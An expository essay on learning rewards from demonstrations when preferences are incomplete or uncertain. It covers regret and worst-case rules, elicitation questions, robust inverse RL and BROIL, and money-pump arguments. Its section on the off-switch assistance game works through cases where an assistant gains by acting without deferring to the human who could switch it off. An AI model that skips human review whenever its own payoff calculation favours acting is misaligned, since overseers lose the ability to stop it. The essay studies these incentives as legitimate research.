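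The worst-case rule has a problem with learned rewards because it compares returns under different rewards, and demonstrations can't determine a constant added to every return under a reward. If the learner adds 10 to all the returns at w = 0.8, every route has its worst case at w = 0.2, and the rule switches from C to B. Regret and expected value avoid this problem because the constant cancels. But demonstrations of optimal behaviour also can't rule out multiplying the returns at w = 0.8 by 10, which makes both of these rules choose A. Neither change affects E-admissibility or maximality.

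Minimax regret can also depend on options the learner rejects. Suppose a very fast and dangerous route scores (12, 0). Its return at w = 0.8 is 9.6, which raises C's largest regret to 5.1 and leaves A's at 3.6. The new route's own largest regret is 4.4, so the learner switches from C to A.

For courier I, who has both rewards and no exchange rate, adding the average weight 0.5 to the set leaves I's preferences unchanged but can change which options are E-admissible. In a choice between A, B and a route that scores (6, 6), the third route is best at 0.5 but at neither of the original weights. A rule for courier I shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sets the learner stores. The learner can add all the mixtures before applying E-admissibility, or use maximality, which depends only on the order. For courier U, who has one unknown weight, 0.5 is an extra hypothesis, so it makes sense for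 the E-admissible options to change.

### What a question is worth

With even odds, A+ has an expected value of 5.5 and B has 5.0, so a learner unsure about courier U's weight should choose A+. Courier I's unanimity order does not rank A+ against B, so the learner can reasonably choose either for I.

The two couriers also differ in what the learner gains by asking. If the learner finds out U's weight before choosing between A and B, U always gets 6.8 instead of an average of 5.0, so the information is worth 1.8. One answer to "A or B?" is nearly as good, because with β = 1, U answers correctly 97% of the time, which raises the average to 6.7. Asking "A+ or A?" is worth nothing. If the learner is already 90% sure that the weight is 0.8, even perfect information adds only 0.36.

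Courier I has no weight to learn. A learner that mistakes courier I for courier U will still calculate that asking is worth 1.8, and will press for an answer. If courier I then sticks to that answer to be consistent, the learner will recover a weight that its own question created.

If the learner is uncertain about which set of weights courier I has, asking the courier a question that allows the answer "cannot compare" can still help reduce that uncertainty without forcing a trade-off.

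*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) presents a method that asks the user questions only when necessary. Before any user is involved, the program computes an approximate list of the policies that are best under at least one set of weights on the reward's components. To compare two of them for a particular user, it first checks whether one is at least as good on every component, then whether all the sets of weights still possible for that user favor the same policy. If neither check decides between them, it may ask the user. It picks the question that divides 1,000 random sets of weights most evenly, and discards those that contradict the answer.

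On random problems with 128 states and three weights, this took about 16 questions per user, compared with 42 for an earlier interactive method with similar accuracy. However, it needed about 14,600 seconds of computing time for 50 simulated users, compared with 350 for the earlier method. It also assumes that every user is like courier U. If it asks courier I to choose between A and B, it will discard 0.2 or 0.8 whatever the answer is.

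### Policies that limit regret

A decision process has far too many policies for a table of regrets. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, as before, and solve

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{g}\;(r\cdot g-r\cdot f).$$

Here f is the learner's policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the reward r and the rival policy g that make f look worst. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

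1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of rewards and rivals.
2. Search the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when the second step finds nothing worse than what is already on the list. The second step is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Ordinary planners save time by working backwards one time step at a time, but doing that here would let the adversary use a different reward at each time step.

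If the remaining regret is too large, the user answers questions of the form "Is the reward for this action at least b?" Regan and Boutilier note that people can do this by comparing an outcome with a gamble, without giving a numerical value. Each answer narrows the range for one reward. Rewards that hardly affect the choice of policy can stay vague, and in their experiments the method found near-optimal policies without a precise reward function.

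More recent work applies the same criterion to other kinds of uncertainty. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also lets the transition probabilities and starting states vary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers language models trained on a learned reward that may be wrong by a limited amount. In one case that can be solved exactly, the best policy gives each lower-scoring answer only the probability needed to limit regret and gives the rest to the top-scoring answer.

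Regan and Boutilier assume that the set of rewards is bounded, but the feasible set recovered from demonstrations is unbounded. Multiplying a feasible reward by a million keeps it feasible and multiplies every regret by a million. The usual remedy is to restrict every reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that nobody knows what bias this particular restriction introduces, and that worst-case methods can be too conservative.

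Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the feasible set. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely biases this average, because it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. Suppose a courier can take a street that leads to a dead end or one that leads to a junction with two ways out. The second street is more likely to be optimal, because the courier can take the better way out. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors without this bias and derive a formula for the average reward in the feasible set. Planning with this average, like planning with the posterior mean, minimises the expected loss, but it ranks every pair of policies, even those on which the rewards in the set disagree.

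### An estimate with a guaranteed error

A learner may only need to report how much a person prefers one policy to another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this as one of many possible uses of a feasible set. For any use, they define a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad output x would be if r were the person's reward, and choose

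$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R} L(r,x).$$

The worst-case loss for a given use of the data is called the data's "uninformativeness" for that use. If it is too high, the learner has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

The Rob-ReL algorithm compares two policies by finding the smallest and largest differences in their expected return, m and M, across all feasible rewards. The best estimate of the difference is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. The data can include demonstrations by people known to be nearly optimal and comparisons of trajectories or whole policies.

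In the paper's experiment, a simulated person called Alice likes or dislikes three kinds of object on a road, and the learner estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimates 0.2, with an error of up to 0.82. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

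The interval contains zero, so the unanimity order leaves Alice's two policies unranked, even though the estimate is positive. It also leaves A+ and B unranked, because their difference is −3.1 at w = 0.2 and 4.1 at w = 0.8. The estimate for that pair is 0.5, with a possible error of 3.6. For courier U, one of the two differences is correct, and the estimate limits the error whichever one it is. For courier I, no single true difference exists, so the guarantee does not apply. The learner should report both numbers.

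A hedge can even be a reward that the data have ruled out. Courier U's weight is either 0.2 or 0.8, but the single estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli note that the safest reward to report need not belong to the feasible set, which they find counterintuitive because researchers have focused on recovering rewards from inside it.

### Mixing the average with the worst cases

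With a posterior, a learner can give extra attention to bad outcomes without considering only the worst one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL, which maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[\psi]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi].$$

In the simplest version, ψ is a policy's expected return under a reward drawn from the posterior. The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. At λ = 1 the learner maximises expected value, and at λ = 0 it maximises the average over the worst cases. With a finite sample of rewards, the optimisation problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

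One of the paper's examples is a factory whose machines have expensive parts. Doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, especially for old machines. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces parts. At λ = 0, the best policy always replaces them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that.

Another example is a grid on which a demonstrator reaches the exit by crossing only white squares. The learner must act in a corner the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. A learner that plans with the average reward takes the shortcut. If ψ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, a cautious learner avoids red altogether, so that a penalty on red can't make it do worse than the demonstrator. If ψ is the return itself, a cautious learner takes a short route through one red square, because white squares may carry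 a penalty too, which would add up over a long detour. Equally cautious learners can therefore behave differently, depending on whether ψ subtracts the demonstrator's return.

In this example, BROIL did better than maximum-entropy IRL and an earlier worst-case method, on average and in the tail. Brown and colleagues scored all the methods under the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform if that posterior were wrong. To use BROIL for courier I, a learner would have to invent probabilities for I's two rewards.

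### When an assistant should defer

Sometimes the learner can hand the decision back. Benavoli and colleagues study this in an assistance game, based on an earlier "off-switch game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The human first states some preferences, and the assistant uses them to form a posterior over the human's utility. There is a status quo, o, and the assistant has a proposal, x. It has three possible moves:

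- Act: carry out x.
- Do nothing: leave o in place.
- Defer: let the human either accept x or switch the assistant off, which leaves o in place.

The assistant's payoff is the human's own utility. If the human has one utility function ν and makes no mistakes, deferring always gives the better of the two options. It is therefore at least as good as acting or doing nothing:

$$\mathbb E[\max(\nu(x),\nu(o))]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb E[\nu(x)],\,\mathbb E[\nu(o)]).$$

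If courier U currently takes B and the assistant proposes A, deferring has an expected value of 6.8 at even odds, compared with 5.0 for either alternative, the same difference of 1.8 as before. An assistant that already knows the utility neither gains nor loses by deferring.

This changes if U makes mistakes. If U is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, deferring has an expected value of 6.7. Acting is better once the assistant is more than 97% sure that the weight is 0.8, which is also how often U chooses correctly. The assistant should therefore defer until it is more reliable than the human. Benavoli and colleagues use a different error model and get similar results. If the human makes mistakes, deferring is never optimal for an assistant that is certain, but it may be optimal for one that is uncertain.

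One experiment simulated 1,000 people, each of whom stated 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred to the human, because it was always certain. Three assistants that used different versions of the posterior made similar decisions to one another and sometimes deferred. If answering takes the human any time or effort, an assistant that is certain will never defer, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

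### Deferring when the human has several utilities

An assistant that assumes the human has one utility will treat wavering between unranked options as error and, if it is certain, stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human leave pairs unranked. Payoffs become vectors with one number for each utility, and the human accepts x only if it is better than o, and otherwise keeps o. They conclude that this restores the earlier results, in particular that neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring if the human makes no mistakes.

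This is correct for an assistant that is certain but can fail for one that is uncertain. The proof applies the inequality above to each utility separately, which requires the human to get the higher value on every utility, and a human who keeps o when the options are unranked does not meet that requirement.

Suppose an action x changes the human's two utilities, relative to doing nothing (o), by either (10, −1) or (−1, 10), with even odds. In both cases x and o are unranked, so the human keeps o, and deferring to the human changes nothing. Taking x without deferring raises each utility by 4.5 on average, so it is better than deferring on both. Having the human accept x whenever the two are unranked wouldn't solve the problem. If the possible changes were (−10, 1) and (1, −10), again with even odds, deferring would lose 4.5 on each utility on average, and doing nothing would be better.

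A defender of deferring could reject the averaging. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses Statewise Maximality, the principle that you need not rank a gamble below an alternative if the gamble is guaranteed not to turn out worse. Deferring meets this condition in the first example, because o is never worse than x.

But Statewise Maximality conflicts with another plausible principle, Stochastic Dominance, which requires you to prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose courier I must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives A+ on heads and B on tails, and the second gives B on heads and A on tails. Both offer the same chance of B, but the first offers A+ instead of A, so Stochastic Dominance requires the courier to prefer it. Statewise Maximality allows the courier not to prefer it, because the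 two gambles' outcomes are unranked whichever way the coin lands.

Benavoli and colleagues also say that deferring is always dominated if the human makes mistakes and the assistant is certain. This is too pessimistic under the Pareto rule. If courier I accepts A half the time and keeps B half the time, the average scores are (5, 5). Neither A nor B is better than this on both speed and safety, so neither dominates deferring. Mistakes make deferring dominated only when one route dominates the other. Their conclusion holds under the other rule they consider, which keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, because A is best on speed and B on safety.

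Allowing incomparability therefore means that an assistant that is certain no longer has to overrule people just because they waver between unranked options. It doesn't guarantee that deferring is always best. Courier I may still want to make the decision personally, but these payoffs leave out that further preference.

### Choices made one at a time

Choices that are each acceptable can together lead to a bad result. Suppose courier I has booked A+ for tomorrow. A dispatcher offers to exchange it for B, and later B for A. A learner that accepts any offer not ranked below the current booking may accept both, leaving courier I with A, which is slower and more dangerous than A+. The same sequence would be a mistake for courier U, whatever U's weight is. With even odds, a learner that maximises expected value refuses the first exchange, because A+ is worth 5.5 and B 5.0.

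Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, since a trader could charge for every round. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses these sequences to argue that rational preferences must be complete. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that this argument depends on a further, probably false assumption about how agents choose. The learner's behaviour in the example depends on it treating each offer separately.

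One simple policy is to accept an offer only if it is strictly better than the current booking. Courier I then keeps A+. But suppose the courier starts with A, and the dispatcher offers B now and will later offer A+ only to couriers who took B. Under this policy, the courier refuses B and stays with A, although accepting B would have allowed a later switch to A+.

Under a second policy, the learner never accepts anything worse than an option it gave up earlier. After exchanging A+ for B, it refuses A. This prevents the original loss, but it doesn't make the learner take B to reach A+.

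Comparing whole plans solves both problems. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent picks, from the plans acceptable at the time, one that no other plan beat earlier. When the courier starts with A, the agent rules out keeping A because the plan to reach A+ through B is better. It can still choose to end with either B or A+. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. *On money pumps* proves more generally that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still avoid both.

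An agent's earlier choices may gradually remove its freedom to go either way on unranked pairs, until it acts as if its preferences were complete. A critical comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the rule only moves this problem to the beginning, because an agent that commits to a plan at the start loses that freedom immediately.

Suppose courier I exchanges A+ for B and then refuses A, as the second policy requires. Someone with a complete ranking of B over A+ over A would make the same choices, so a learner given only this sequence could fit it with a single reward.
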